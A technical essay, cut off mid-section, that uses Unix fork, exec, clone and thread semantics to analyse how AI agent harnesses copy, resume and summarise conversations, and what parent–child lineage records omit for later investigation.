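# Fork, exec, clone and thread semantics as models for branching AI agent contexts

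## Unix processes, agent contexts and the parent–child record

Unix-like operating systems, including Linux, have separate operations for creating and changing running programs. Fork copies a running program. Exec replaces a running program with a different one. Clone, which is specific to Linux, starts a new task and lets the caller choose what that task shares with the old one. Threads are tasks that share nearly everything, including memory.

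AI agents have recently gained a similar set of operations. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and calling outside services. The software that runs it can copy its conversation into a second agent, start a helper that has seen none of the conversation, let several agents edit the same files, or stop an agent and resume it later. Records of this work often describe the relationship between two agents only by which one started the other. The Unix operations can help identify what this description omits.

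### What a process consists of

A process is a running program together with its own memory, open files, credentials and numeric process identifier (PID). The memory holds the program's code and everything it has computed so far. Open files include network connections as well as documents on disk. The credentials are mostly numbers, such as user IDs. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, the real user ID determines who owns the process, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses the effective user ID to determine which shared resources the process may use.

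When fork creates a process, the kernel assigns it a PID and records the creator's PID as its parent PID. The child also gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs. Both PIDs stay the same across exec, so they do not show whether the process has switched to an entirely different program. The parent PID is also not a reliable record of which process created the child, because if the parent exits first, the kernel gives the orphan a new parent, traditionally the first process on the machine.

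### What an agent consists of

The corresponding list for an agent starts with the model, which takes in text and produces text. It keeps no conversation between calls, so each call has to include any earlier text the model needs. The harness is the software around the model that stores the conversation, runs the tools and starts other agents. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as a harness in this sense.

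Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes repeated model calls look like one continuous worker. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a final answer or a tool request, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again, repeating this until a reply contains no tool request. When the user sends another message, the harness includes the conversation so far, with its tool calls. Each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

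The agent context is everything the model receives at one step: the system prompt (standing instructions), the tool definitions, and the message history. The history can include messages from outside the conversation itself. For example, Codex inserts several messages before the user's first one, including a description of the limits on shell commands and a note of the current folder.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement from the model provider's side. The interface is stateless by default, so the caller sends the full history with every request. An exception is "message threads", a beta feature that Anthropic's *Release notes* date to 2 November 2026. With this feature, the server stores the conversation and the caller sends only what is new. But a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a harness still needs its own copy to continue the conversation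 after that.

Copying an agent mostly means copying its transcript. This takes few resources, and the copy is nearly complete because a second instance with the same model, tools and history has the same information as the first. But it also makes the transcript poor evidence of who did what. Anthropic's interface accepts earlier assistant messages that the caller wrote, and a copied history will contain "I have read the log file" even though a different instance read it.

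An agent's working files sit outside its transcript. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* warns that copying a conversation does not copy them, so if the new agent edits a file, the change appears in any other session in the same directory. A prompt may describe what an agent is allowed to do, but the harness and the operating system enforce those permissions from outside the transcript. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted, so an outsider cannot read everything the transcript contains.

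An agent's message history corresponds to a process's memory, and the model with its system prompt corresponds to the program. Working files and tool connections resemble open files, permissions resemble credentials, and the identifier that the harness assigns resembles a PID. The pairing of system prompt and program is the weakest, because the system prompt and the history are both text in the same request. The line between changing an agent's program and editing its memory is therefore much less clear than in Unix.

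Some designers take the comparison between agents and Unix processes literally. *Quine* (2026) runs each LLM agent as a Unix process. Fork creates a child with a new task and the parent's context history, and exec lets an agent clear its memory while keeping its PID and parent. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) adds branching to the operating system for agents that try several fixes at once. Claude Code instead copies context in plain transcript files.

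### Sessions, subagents and lineage

A session is a stored conversation that has an identifier and can be continued later. Claude Code writes each message, tool call and result to a file as it works. Resuming a session reopens it under the same identifier and appends to it. Forking a session copies its history into a new session with a new identifier and leaves the original unchanged.

The terms "thread" and "session" have no consistent meaning across these systems. Codex calls a conversation a thread. Anthropic's *Threads* defines a thread in its hosted agent service as one line of execution inside a session, and a coordinating agent can start more of them. A Unix session is a group of processes that share a terminal. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) defines an agentic session as one agent run or conversation, which is ambiguous when a conversation crashes and continues the next morning,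 since that is arguably one conversation and two runs. From here on, "session" means the stored conversation, and "agent instance" means one running line of model calls with its own context, whatever identifier it carries.

A subagent is an agent instance that another agent starts to do a task and report back. Anthropic documents two kinds of subagent in Claude Code. An ordinary subagent receives its own system prompt, a task message that the launching agent wrote and usually the project's standing instructions, but none of the launcher's conversation or the files the launcher has already read. A fork starts with the launcher's system prompt, tools, model and entire message history. In both cases only a result returns to the launcher's context, so the two look much alike from the launcher's side.

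A lineage relation records how one agent instance came from, continues or shares with another. The simplest is the parent–child edge, which records only which instance started which. People tend to read lineage when something has gone wrong and they want to know which instance acted, what it had read and who had authorised it.

Identifying the instance that acted is difficult. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, shows how to reconstruct a delegation from the tool calls that started subagents and a "spawnedBy" field. But a subagent's transcript can label a message as coming from the user when another agent caused it. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes employees across industries giving agents their own passwords and access tokens, which makes it impossible to tell from the audit log what the agent did and what the person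 did.

It matters what an instance has read, because errors in that text can affect its output. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents a recorder for agent runs, lists tracing how far a bad input's effects have spread as one use of a lineage graph. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording what actually entered the context window, not what the agent could have looked up. For a forked instance, that record has to include everything before the fork, even though the instance fetched none of it itself.

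*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a refund as an example of delegating authority between agents. A department agent asks, on behalf of a second agent that will carry out the refund, for the refund tool and the right to pay up to 5,000 rupees. An automatic check grants neither, because the department agent had no payment right to pass on. A parent–child edge alone between the two agents would be accurate but would omit the request and the refusal. Human approvals raise the same difficulty. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the US standards agency NIST has asked industry how organisations can keep accountability for agent actions tied to human approval.

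### The payment-service example

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's payment service has charged some customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent, instance A, to find out why. A reads the logs, the code and an internal guide to the payment provider. It finds that the service resends a charge when the provider is slow to respond. The guide is out of date on one point, since the provider keeps a charge's reference number for one day, not the seven days listed. A also asks for permission to refund one of the affected customers, and the developer agrees on the condition that a fix is ready first.

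A now forks twice. Instance B starts with a copy of A's history and makes the service put a reference number on every charge, so the provider can recognise a repeat. Instance C starts with another copy of that history and makes the service check its own database before charging. Then A starts instance D, a reviewer, with a task message containing the two patches and a request to find faults in them. D gets nothing else from the conversation.

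By this time A's context is nearly full, so the harness replaces A's history with a summary. A then sends the refund, but the machine crashes before the harness writes the result to the transcript. An hour later, the developer resumes A's session under its old identifier.

A record of who started whom comes out like this:

```
A  coding agent
├── B  first fix
├── C  second fix
└── D  reviewer
```

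The tree is accurate, and it may be enough for adding up costs. But it connects B, C and D to A in the same way, so it doesn't show what each inherited. If the mistake in the guide is discovered, B and C both need checking because they had A's reading of the guide in context from their first step, and B is the more urgent. D had that reading only if the task message repeated it. B and C also have the developer's agreement to a refund in their histories and could mistake it for permission, whereas D has never seen it.

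The tree has one entry per identifier, so it omits the summary and the resumption, neither of which creates a new one. Yet the summary may be the most important event. According to Anthropic's documentation, detailed instructions from early in a conversation can be lost when Claude Code summarises it, and "only once a fix is ready" could have been lost this way. An investigator would want to know whether that condition was still in A's context when A sent the refund.

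| Event | Identifier | What the instance has in context afterwards | In the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forks B and C | New for each | A's history up to the fork, plus a task | An edge from A |
| A starts D | New | A task message with two patches | An edge from A |
| The harness summarises A's history | Same | The summary | Nothing |
| The developer resumes A | Same | The summary and whatever the harness saved after it | Nothing |

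Real records come close to this picture. AAIF's *Agent observability*, a guide that compares several agent projects, finds that a run can be rebuilt as a tree in all of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's telemetry nests a subagent's work under the tool call that launched it and starts a new tree for each user prompt. A's work after the crash would normally appear under its own root, and the session identifier would connect it to the earlier work without showing that anything had happened in between.

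Comparing transcripts is a limited substitute for a parent–child record. Anybody can open B's file and see that it begins with A's history, but only while both files exist, and Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default. The comparison also takes a lot of reading, and matching text shows that two instances had the same history but not how the second one got it.

Some systems keep these operations separate. *L3M* (2026) has one operation for rewinding an agent to an earlier turn and another for forking a new agent from that turn. However, a single parent–child edge is simple, and nearly any harness that starts agents can supply it. It is still unclear whether forking, starting fresh, replacing a history and resuming each need their own lineage relation, or whether a parent–child edge with a few extra fields would serve the investigator just as well.

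## What fork, exec and clone each copy, replace and share

Process 400 can start process 500 with a fork, a fork followed by an exec, or a clone call that leaves both processes using the same memory. What the two processes have in common depends on which method was used. The Unix manuals list the differences for memory, open files, signals and identifiers.

### Fork

Fork takes no arguments. The original process (the parent) and its copy (the child) both continue from where fork returns. According to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the call returns the child's PID in the parent and 0 in the child, so the program can test the value and do something different in each. If the kernel can't create the child, fork returns -1.

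The child has a new PID, but its memory has the same content as the parent's at the moment of the fork. After that, a write by one process does not change the other's memory.

Copying all that memory straight away would be slow, so Linux uses copy-on-write. The kernel manages memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, and for each process it keeps tables that list where the pages are. On a fork it copies the tables but not the pages, and it makes the pages read-only for both processes. When either process tries to write to a page, the kernel makes a private copy of that one page and lets the write go ahead. The programs run as if the kernel had copied everything at the start.

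The child does not inherit the parent's pending signals (notifications that the kernel delivers to a process, such as a request to stop), timers, or unfinished background reads and writes, and its CPU time count starts at zero. A Linux program can also mark regions of memory that the child should not get, or should get filled with zeros.

Fork copies part of the state of an open file and shares the rest. When a process opens a file, the kernel gives it a number called a file descriptor. The descriptor refers to a kernel record, the open file description, which holds the current position in the file (the file offset) and some settings. Fork gives the child copies of the parent's descriptors, but each copy refers to the same open file description as the original. The child's descriptor therefore stays open if the parent closes its own, but if the parent writes ten bytes, the child's position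 in the file also moves by ten bytes.

A short example shows both behaviours. Here `write` sends text directly to the kernel:

```
fd = open("log.txt")          # a new, empty file
count = 1
write(fd, "start\n")
pid = fork()
if pid == 0:                  # only the child does this
    count = count + 1
    write(fd, "child " + count + "\n")
    exit()
wait(pid)                     # only the parent gets here
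write(fd, "parent " + count + "\n")
```

Afterwards, `log.txt` contains:

```
start
child 2
parent 1
```

The child raised `count` to 2, but the parent still printed 1 because each process has its own memory. The two processes did share the position in the file. It was at byte 6 after "start" and its line break, and the child's line moved it to byte 14, where the parent's line then began. If fork had copied the position, the parent would have started from byte 6 and overwritten the child's line. Two processes that open the same file separately have this problem because each open call creates a new open file description with its own position.

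The child likewise inherits file locks that belong to the open file description but not those that belong to the parent process. The 2024 edition of POSIX, the standard that defines a common set of Unix interfaces, also lets a program prevent the child from getting a copy of a file descriptor by setting the descriptor's FD_CLOFORK flag, according to The Open Group's *fork*.

### Exec

According to the Open Group, programmers call fork either to start a second line of execution in the same program or to run a different program. In the second case, the child calls exec soon after the fork.

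Exec takes a program file's name, a list of arguments and a set of environment variables, which are named text values such as the location of the user's home folder. The kernel discards the calling process's memory, loads the new program into fresh memory and starts it from the beginning. If exec succeeds, it never returns, because the code that called it is gone. The Linux manual page, Ubuntu's *execve*, warns against describing this as executing a new process, since "there is no new process". The process keeps its PID, parent PID and real user ID, though some program files change its effective user ID.

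Exec also discards anything that depended on the old memory. The kernel ends every other thread in the process, detaches shared memory, and cancels timers and unfinished background reads and writes. It resets any signal that the old program handled with its own function, because that function no longer exists, but signals the old program ignored stay ignored, because ignoring a signal needs no code. Linux also changes the process's displayed name to that of the new program file, which helps anyone watching a list of processes, since the PID stays the same.

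Open files stay open across exec by default and keep their positions. If a process has written 23 bytes to a log and then calls exec, the new program can continue writing at byte 23. But the new program has no variable holding the log's descriptor number, because exec replaced the old program's memory. So by convention, Unix programs read input from descriptor 0, write output to descriptor 1 and error messages to descriptor 2.

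Shells, the programs that run typed commands, depend on this. To run `sort < names.txt > sorted.txt`, the shell forks. The child, still running the shell's code, opens `names.txt` as descriptor 0 and `sorted.txt` as descriptor 1, then calls exec to become `sort`. `sort` needs no code for finding either file. The child changed only its own descriptors, so the parent shell's input and output stay the same.

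A program may also have open files or network connections that the next program should not use. It can set the close-on-exec flag on their descriptors, and the kernel then closes them during exec. The flag has no effect on fork, so a forked child that never calls exec keeps those descriptors.

When exec fails, for instance because the file doesn't exist, it usually returns an error to the old program. In rare cases it fails after the kernel has torn down the old program's memory but before it has finished building the new program's, and the kernel kills the process.

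### Clone and threads

Fork has fixed rules about what to copy and what to share, whereas a program that calls clone sets flags for individual resources. CS50's *clone, __clone2, clone3*, a Harvard course's copy of the Linux manual page, lists more than twenty of these. Six matter most here:

| Flag | If the caller sets it | If the caller leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| CLONE_VM | Both tasks use the same memory | The child gets a copy of the memory |
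| CLONE_FS | Both have one current directory, root directory and default permission mask for new files | The child gets a copy of these settings |
| CLONE_FILES | Both use one table of descriptors, so closing a file in one closes it in the other | The child gets its own descriptors, which refer to the same open file descriptions |
| CLONE_SIGHAND | Both use one table of signal handlers | The child gets a copy of the table |
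| CLONE_THREAD | The child joins the caller's thread group and has the same PID | The child starts a new thread group with a new PID |
| CLONE_PARENT | The child's parent is the caller's parent | The child's parent is the caller |

Some clone flags require others. CLONE_THREAD requires CLONE_SIGHAND, which requires CLONE_VM. The signal handler table holds the addresses of functions in memory, so it would be of little use to a task with different memory. CLONE_VM, CLONE_FS and CLONE_FILES can each be used alone, so two tasks can share memory while having separate PIDs.

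With clone, a forked process and a thread are two settings of one call:

```
forked process:  clone(SIGCHLD)
thread:          clone(CLONE_VM | CLONE_FS | CLONE_FILES |
                       CLONE_SIGHAND | CLONE_THREAD)
```

SIGCHLD is the signal the kernel sends to the parent when the child ends. It isn't a sharing flag, so the first line copies everything that clone can copy. The standard C library on Linux implements fork by calling clone this way. The second line simplifies what a thread library does. A real library also adds some flags for its own bookkeeping and gives each thread its own stack, the memory that holds a function's working variables.

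Each task has its own thread ID (TID), and each thread group has a thread-group ID (TGID), which is the TID of the group's first thread. The number that programs know as the PID is really the TGID. Suppose process 400 starts a program as process 500, the program creates a thread, and that thread then forks:

| Task | TID | TGID, known to programs as the PID | Parent PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's first thread | 500 | 500 | 400 |
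| The thread that it creates | 501 | 500 | 400 |
| The process that thread 501 forks | 502 | 502 | 500 |

The parent column is misleading in two of the three rows. Thread 500 created thread 501, but the parent of 501 is 400, because a new thread has the same parent as its creator. Thread 501 created process 502, but the parent PID identifies the whole thread group, and any thread in the group can wait for 502 to finish. CLONE_PARENT has a similar effect on separate processes, making the new process a sibling of its creator. The parent PID mainly shows which process the kernel will notify when the child ends. It may not identify the task that made the call, even while every process involved is still running.

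The parent PID also doesn't show what two tasks share. Linux has a separate call, kcmp, that tests whether two processes share their memory, their descriptor table or some other resource. What they share can change while they run. If two processes share a descriptor table through CLONE_FILES and one of them calls exec, the kernel gives that one its own copy of the table. A record of the clone flags could therefore soon be out of date.

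Plan 9, an operating system that Bell Labs developed after Unix, had a call of this kind before Linux did. The manual page *FORK(2)* describes this call, rfork, which offers three options for some resources where clone usually has two. A new process can share its parent's descriptor table, copy it or start with an empty one, and the same goes for environment variables and the process's view of the file system. Memory can only be shared or copied, and the stack is never shared. Plan 9's fork is rfork with three flags set. Without the flag that asks for a new process, rfork changes the caller, so a process can replace its own descriptor table with an empty one and keep running under the same PID.

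### Forking a process that has threads

When a process with several threads calls fork, the child gets a copy of all the memory but only of the thread that made the call. This causes trouble with locks, which threads use to take turns with shared data, because fork copies each lock's current state along with the rest of memory.

Suppose thread 1 forks while thread 2 is allocating memory and holds the lock on the list of free blocks. In the child, the lock is still held, but thread 2 doesn't exist to release it. The first time the child tries to allocate memory, it waits for the lock forever. In the parent, thread 2 finishes and releases the lock, and the program continues normally. Bugs like this are hard to reproduce because they depend on what another thread was doing at the instant of the fork.

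POSIX therefore limits the child of a multithreaded process, until it calls exec, to a short list of functions that don't depend on such locks. The list excludes malloc, the standard function for reserving memory. A program can also register functions that run just before and after each fork to leave its locks in a consistent state, but every library that uses locks has to do the same.

Copying all the threads would avoid the abandoned lock. In the Solaris thread library, fork used to copy every thread, and fork1 copied only the calling thread (Oracle, 2020). The Open Group considered adding forkall to the standard but rejected it. If a thread is reading from a file when its process calls forkall, both processes then have a thread reading from that file. The two threads share a file position, so each could get part of the input.

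### Why posix_spawn exists

Fork needs hardware that lets two processes use the same memory addresses for different contents. The copied memory contains addresses that point to other parts of itself, so the copy only works if it appears at the same addresses as the original. Many small embedded machines lack this hardware. They could move whole processes in and out of memory instead, but this is generally too slow for real-time work, according to the POSIX text reproduced in Linux man-pages' *posix_spawn(3p)*.

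The standard therefore has posix_spawn, which creates a process and starts a different program in it with a single call. Its designers wanted it to replace at least half of typical uses of fork. The caller can control six kinds of inheritance: open files, process group, user and group IDs, blocked signals, ignored signals and scheduling. Everything else works as if the program had called fork and then exec. The designers did not try to cover everything a program might do between the two calls, because that would have meant passing in a whole programming language as a parameter.

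On Linux, posix_spawn is built from clone and exec. The Linux man page *posix_spawn(3)* describes the steps for recent versions of the C library. The library calls clone with CLONE_VM, so the child shares the parent's memory and the kernel doesn't copy page tables. It also passes CLONE_VFORK, which suspends the parent until the child has finished with that memory. The child makes the requested changes to its signals, IDs and open files, then calls exec. If one of these steps fails, the child exits with status 127, but posix_spawn may already have returned success and a PID to the parent.

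### The case against fork

Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues (2019), in *A fork() in the road*, argue that operating systems should stop offering fork as a basic operation. They call it a clever hack for the machines of the 1970s. Unix took the name from Project Genie, an earlier system in which a new process either shared its parent's memory or got different memory, but never a copy. Unix made fork copy the parent's memory because this was easy on the PDP-7, the small computer on which Unix began. The system already moved whole processes between memory and disk, so the first fork took only 27 lines of assembly code. Fork is still widely used. A survey the paper cites found 1,304 Ubuntu packages that called fork and only 41 uses of posix_spawn.

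"A fork() in the road" raises several objections to fork's performance. On the paper's test machine, posix_spawn took about half a millisecond regardless of the parent's size, while fork followed by exec took longer as the parent's memory grew. Copy-on-write avoids copying the pages, but the kernel still has to set up the child's page tables. The paper cites fork delays of up to 100 milliseconds in Chrome and of seconds in Node.js programs.

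Copy-on-write also makes it hard to know how much memory processes will need. If a process using 10 GB forks, the two processes could eventually need 20 GB. A kernel could refuse the fork unless it had room for a full copy. By default, Linux allows the fork and, if memory later runs out, kills a process to free some. The database Redis saves its data by forking, so that the child can write a fixed snapshot while the parent keeps serving requests. If the kernel required room for a full copy, Redis could safely use only half of the machine's memory.

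Their other objections concern what fork copies. POSIX now lists 25 special cases in how the parent's state passes to the child, and the designer of any new operating-system feature has to decide what fork does to it. The kernel cannot copy some state, such as the contents of a graphics processor, and it copies the state in memory without interpreting it. This second problem would affect the `log.txt` example if the program collected its output in memory and sent it to the file in batches, as many programs do. If the word "start" were still in memory at the time of the fork, both processes would have a copy, and it would appear in the file twice.

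They argue that inheritance by default is also a security problem, because the child gets every open file and every secret in memory unless the programmer removes it. In their view, fork now suits a small, single-threaded program, such as a shell, that needs close control over its children but little protection from them.

For most uses they propose an improved spawn call. They admit that posix_spawn can't yet do everything, such as moving the child into an isolated environment, and that it reports errors badly. For unusual cases they want calls that can act on another process. A parent would create an empty process, put memory and open files into it piece by piece, and then start it. Programs that use fork only to get copy-on-write memory, like Redis, would have a separate call for taking snapshots. Clone doesn't satisfy them. It makes the choices explicit, but for each resource it offers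 only sharing or copying, so most of fork's problems remain. (Linux has since added a flag that resets the child's signal handlers to their defaults, which is a small exception.)

### The defence

The best argument for keeping fork and exec separate is that the child can run code between them. It can prepare for the next program with the same calls that any process uses on itself, as the shell did for `sort`, and a new kind of setting works there without any change to fork or exec. A single spawn call needs a parameter for every setting a caller might want to change. Baumann and colleagues accept that the separation was a real advantage, and they try to keep it by proposing calls that act on another process.

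In a published exchange that shares its title with the paper *A fork() in the road*, Ulrich Drepper and Orran Krieger disagree about how much of fork is worth saving. Drepper worked on the Linux C library and on the extensions to clone that made threads possible, and Krieger co-wrote the paper. Drepper agrees that fork followed by exec is a "horrible" way to start a program, because exec throws away nearly everything fork has just prepared. But he says the paper confuses this with fork on its own, which he considers the right way to build a program out of several processes. The processes all have the same memory layout, so an address that one stores in shared memory is also valid in the others. He doesn't mind if some features stop working after a fork, since programmers can allow for that. He also credits clone, despite its faults, with making both threads and containers (isolated groups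 of processes) possible on Linux.

Krieger prefers to start each process with spawn and then set up the sharing it needs, so that the programmer has to state what is shared. Drepper also doubts that a privileged process could be trusted if its parent had assembled it from pieces. Krieger replies that the same worry applies to fork and exec, where the parent also sets up the conditions in which the child starts. He suggests having a separate trusted process create privileged processes.

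The paper seems right about starting new programs, and Drepper concedes most of that. It is less convincing about fork without exec, since by its own account the existing proposals for snapshot calls are not yet general enough to cover what programs like Redis do. For lineage records, Krieger's preference for explicit sharing may matter more than speed. A spawn call's arguments specify many of the choices about what the child gets, and a recorder could save them. Fork has no arguments, so anyone reading a record that contains only "fork" must know the rules and the 25 special cases to work out what the child got.

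The argument started again in 2026, partly because of AI agents. Coding agents constantly start small programs such as `git` and the search tool `rg`, which run as ordinary processes, not subagents. Li Chen proposed a Linux feature called spawn templates to make repeated starts of the same program faster, and measured gains of 2 to 5 per cent. In *exec*, the mailing-list thread about the proposal, one kernel reviewer found these gains too small for the added complexity. *Moving beyond fork() + exec()* (Corbet, 2026) reports that the proposal will not enter the kernel in its current form.

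The discussion soon moved on to fork and exec themselves. Guzik (2026), in *exec*, called the idiom terrible and wanted to retire it. Horn (2026), in *exec*, thought that exec combined with vfork, an older variant of fork in which the child borrows the parent's memory, was a decent building block for better interfaces, though not ideal for application programmers to use directly. Ericson (2026), in *exec*, saw the problem in the code that sets up a new process, which is split between clone and exec. Ericson wants the kernel to have a real process that isn't running yet, which is close to what Baumann and colleagues proposed seven years earlier.

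For now, Linux programs still create processes and change programs with the same three operations:

| | Fork | Exec | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | New | Kept | New, or the caller's with CLONE_THREAD |
| Parent PID | The caller's PID | Kept | The caller's PID, or the caller's parent with CLONE_PARENT or CLONE_THREAD |
| Copied | Memory, descriptors, current directory, signal handlers | The descriptor table, if another process was sharing it | Each of these resources whose flag is not set |
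| Replaced | Nothing, though timers, pending signals and CPU time start afresh | The program, its memory and its signal handlers; other threads end | Nothing by default |
| Shared afterwards | Open file descriptions, including the position in each file | Any open file descriptions that the process already shared and did not close | Each resource whose flag is set, and open file descriptions in either case |

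## Copying a conversation into a second agent

A context fork starts a new agent instance with a copy of another instance's message history. In the payment-service example, B and C both start this way, so neither has to read the logs again. Products use the word "fork" for two arrangements. In one, the new instance does a task and sends a single result back to the instance that started it. In the other, the new instance becomes an independent session and returns nothing.

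### Forks that return a result

A developer can start a forked subagent in Claude Code by typing `/subtask` and a task, and by default the model can also start one on its own. The fork works in the background while the original conversation continues, and its final result arrives there as a message. According to Anthropic, the fork has its own agent ID but shares the original conversation's session ID, and Claude Code writes the fork's transcript to a separate file in the original session's folder.

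Deep Agents, LangChain's open-source framework for building agents, gained a similar feature in 2026. Bengre and Curme (2026), in *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, describe its two context modes, which a developer sets when defining a subagent. An "isolated" subagent, the default, receives only a task description. A "fork" subagent receives the conversation of the supervisor, the agent that delegates the work. The fork happens in four steps:

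1. The supervisor makes a tool call that names the subagent and describes the task.
2. The framework copies the supervisor's history and removes that last tool call from the copy.
3. It adds the task description to the end as a user message, together with a fixed explanation of the subagent's role.
4. The subagent works, and its final message goes back to the supervisor as the result of the tool call.

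Without the second step, the copy would end with an unanswered request to start a subagent. According to LangChain, the fork gets the history in its current form, so if the framework has already replaced the supervisor's older messages with a summary, the fork gets the summary. Traces of the fork's work include the ID of the tool call that started the fork. This ID identifies the fork's origin more precisely than a parent–child edge, because a supervisor may start the same subagent many times with different histories.

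IBM's coding assistant, Bob, sets inheritance separately for each subagent it starts. IBM says a subagent doesn't see the parent's conversation unless Bob sets `fork_context: true`. Two subagents of the same type can therefore differ in whether they inherited the conversation, so an investigator could not tell from their type alone which one had it.

These forks resemble a Unix child process that reports to its parent when it ends. A waiting Unix parent receives little more than a numeric exit status, but a parent agent receives text that becomes part of its own history. If B's report repeats the mistaken seven-day figure from the guide, A now has the figure twice, the second time as B's finding. A parent–child edge doesn't show that information passed from A to B at the start or from B to A at the end.

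### Forks that become separate sessions

Claude Code's `/branch` command forks the session and switches the developer into the copy, though the developer can return to the original. Adding `--fork-session` when resuming a session from the command line also makes a copy. Unlike a Unix fork, which leaves both processes running, `/branch` leaves only the copy active. Anthropic explains that the existing Claude Code process now writes to the copy, so the session ID changes but the PID stays the same.

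The `/fork` command is closer to its Unix namesake. It copies the conversation into a new background session while the current session keeps running. Anthropic's *agent view* page describes a background session as a full conversation that runs without a terminal, so the developer can open it and reply at any time. But if the developer has turned off agent view, the screen that lists these sessions, `/fork` starts a forked subagent instead. A reader could not tell which of the two happened from a log that contains only the command.

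Other programs can copy a Codex conversation by calling `thread/fork`. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation says that this call copies a thread's stored history into a new thread with its own ID and sends a `thread/started` notification. The program can then send messages to either thread. Starting an empty thread sends the same notification. In the documentation's examples, both notifications contain only the new thread's ID, so a program could not tell from the notification alone whether the new thread was a copy or empty. Real notifications may contain more, since the examples look abbreviated.

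A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a common interface between code editors and coding agents, would add a `session/fork` method. The method was originally meant to let an editor request a summary or a pull request description without adding the request to the user's conversation. The agent returns a new session ID and leaves the source session unchanged. The editor supplies the working directory and the list of tool servers, partly because Claude does not keep a session's tool-server settings, so an inactive session has none to copy. The new session's history may therefore include calls to tools that it doesn't have. This fork is a little like clone because the caller chooses some of what the new session gets.

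| Operation | What it copies | New identifier | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code forked subagent | System prompt, tools, model and history | Agent ID, inside the same session | Final result to the original conversation |
| deepagents "fork" mode | Current history and state, without the delegating tool call | None for the conversation; traces include the tool call's ID | Final message to the supervisor, as a tool result |
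| Claude Code `/branch` and `--fork-session` | Conversation so far | Session ID | The new session |
| Claude Code `/fork`, with agent view on | Conversation so far | Session ID | A new background session |
| Codex `thread/fork` | Stored history | Thread ID | The new thread |
| Agent Client Protocol `session/fork` | Whole history, or the part before a chosen position | Session ID | The new session |

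The boundary between the two arrangements isn't sharp. In Claude Code, a developer can open a forked subagent's transcript while the subagent is running and send it new instructions, so its final result may reflect messages that the original instance never received.

### The fork point

The fork point is the message where the two histories diverge. By default it is the latest message, but an agent can also fork from an earlier one. A Unix process can't do this, because fork copies memory as it is at the moment of the call.

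In November 2026, the Agent Client Protocol's proposal gained a way to choose an earlier fork point, though the feature is still marked unstable. The agent announces cursors, which mark positions where it can fork. The editor passes one back, and the new session gets only the history before that position. A user can then edit an old message by forking just before it and sending a different one. An earlier version used message IDs, but a message ID doesn't show whether the agent can fork there, and some useful positions are not at a message.

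Some products already display the fork point. Moltis' *session branching* page shows each forked session indented under its parent with the label `fork@N`, where N is the position of the message where the fork occurred. This label is more informative than a parent–child edge and requires one extra number.

However, the number has to refer to the right version of the history. Suppose A's history has 60 messages, the harness replaces the first 50 with a summary, and A then forks. Recording this as "forked at message 60" would imply that the new instance had all 60 messages, when it had a summary and the last ten. If the developer's condition about the refund was in message 12, the new instance may never have had it. Message IDs have a similar problem, because the Agent Client Protocol doesn't require a fork to keep its source's message IDs, and the fork doesn't inherit the source's cursors.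 A usable record would need to include the source session, a position in that session's numbering, and whether a summary had replaced earlier messages.

### Prompt caching and copy-on-write

Prompt caching reduces the work of forking a context, much as copy-on-write reduces the work of a Unix fork. When a model processes a prompt, it computes internal values for each token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English. These values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the provider can store and reuse them if a later request begins with exactly the same text.

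B's first request contains A's history followed by B's task. The provider has already cached the values for most of the history, so it has little to process beyond the task. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* page for Claude Code, an ordinary subagent's first request can't use its parent's cache because the subagent has a different system prompt and tools.

Prompt caching only partly resembles copy-on-write. A process that changes one page in the middle of its copy-on-write memory still shares all the others. A prompt cache works only up to the first difference, and the provider must process everything after that again. Requests to Anthropic's models begin with the tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages, so an agent that changes one tool definition can't reuse any of the cached history.

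To reuse the parent's cache, harnesses change as little as possible and put anything new at the end. Claude Code's `/fork` adds its instruction to work in isolation after the copied conversation. LangChain recommends against giving a deepagents fork its own system prompt unless it needs extra instructions. Claude Code gives a forked subagent exactly its parent's tools, whereas an ordinary subagent loses several. A fork at the nesting limit still has the tool for starting subagents, although the tool only returns an error. Caching gives developers a financial reason to pass on everything the parent had, whether or not the fork needs it. Baumann and colleagues criticised Unix's fork for encouraging the same habit.

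Prompt caching also differs from copy-on-write in two ways that affect how much a cache record can show. First, copy-on-write pages stay available as long as a process uses them, but cached text expires after five minutes without use by default, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation. Expiry affects cost and speed but not the response. Second, processes share copy-on-write pages because one process created another, whereas any request from the same organisation to the same model can use the cache if it starts with the same text (on some platforms it must also come from the same workspace). Two sessions that a developer starts separately in one folder can therefore share cached text, so a cache hit is evidence of matching text but does not show that one agent came from the other.

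### What a fork costs

Whether a fork is cheaper than a fresh start depends on how much a fresh agent would have to read again. Suppose the shared history has H tokens and the fresh agent needs R tokens of files to do the same task. Each agent then makes n requests to finish the work. Let w be the price of writing a token to the cache and r the price of reading one from it. Ignoring costs that are about the same for both:

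```
fork        = n × H × r
fresh start = R × w + (n − 1) × R × r
```

The fork reads the whole history from the cache on every request. The fresh agent processes and caches the files once, then reads them from the cache on each later request. The formula slightly favours the fresh start because it omits that agent's own system prompt and the tokens it generates to ask for the files. It also assumes that the parent's cache is still available and that neither agent's cache expires.

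Take a history of 100,000 tokens and a fresh agent that needs 50,000 tokens of files. Anthropic's *Pricing* page estimates a 100 kB documentation page at 25,000 tokens, so this is about two long pages. The table uses Anthropic's prices on 5 December 2026 for two of its models, and the September 2026 prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page:

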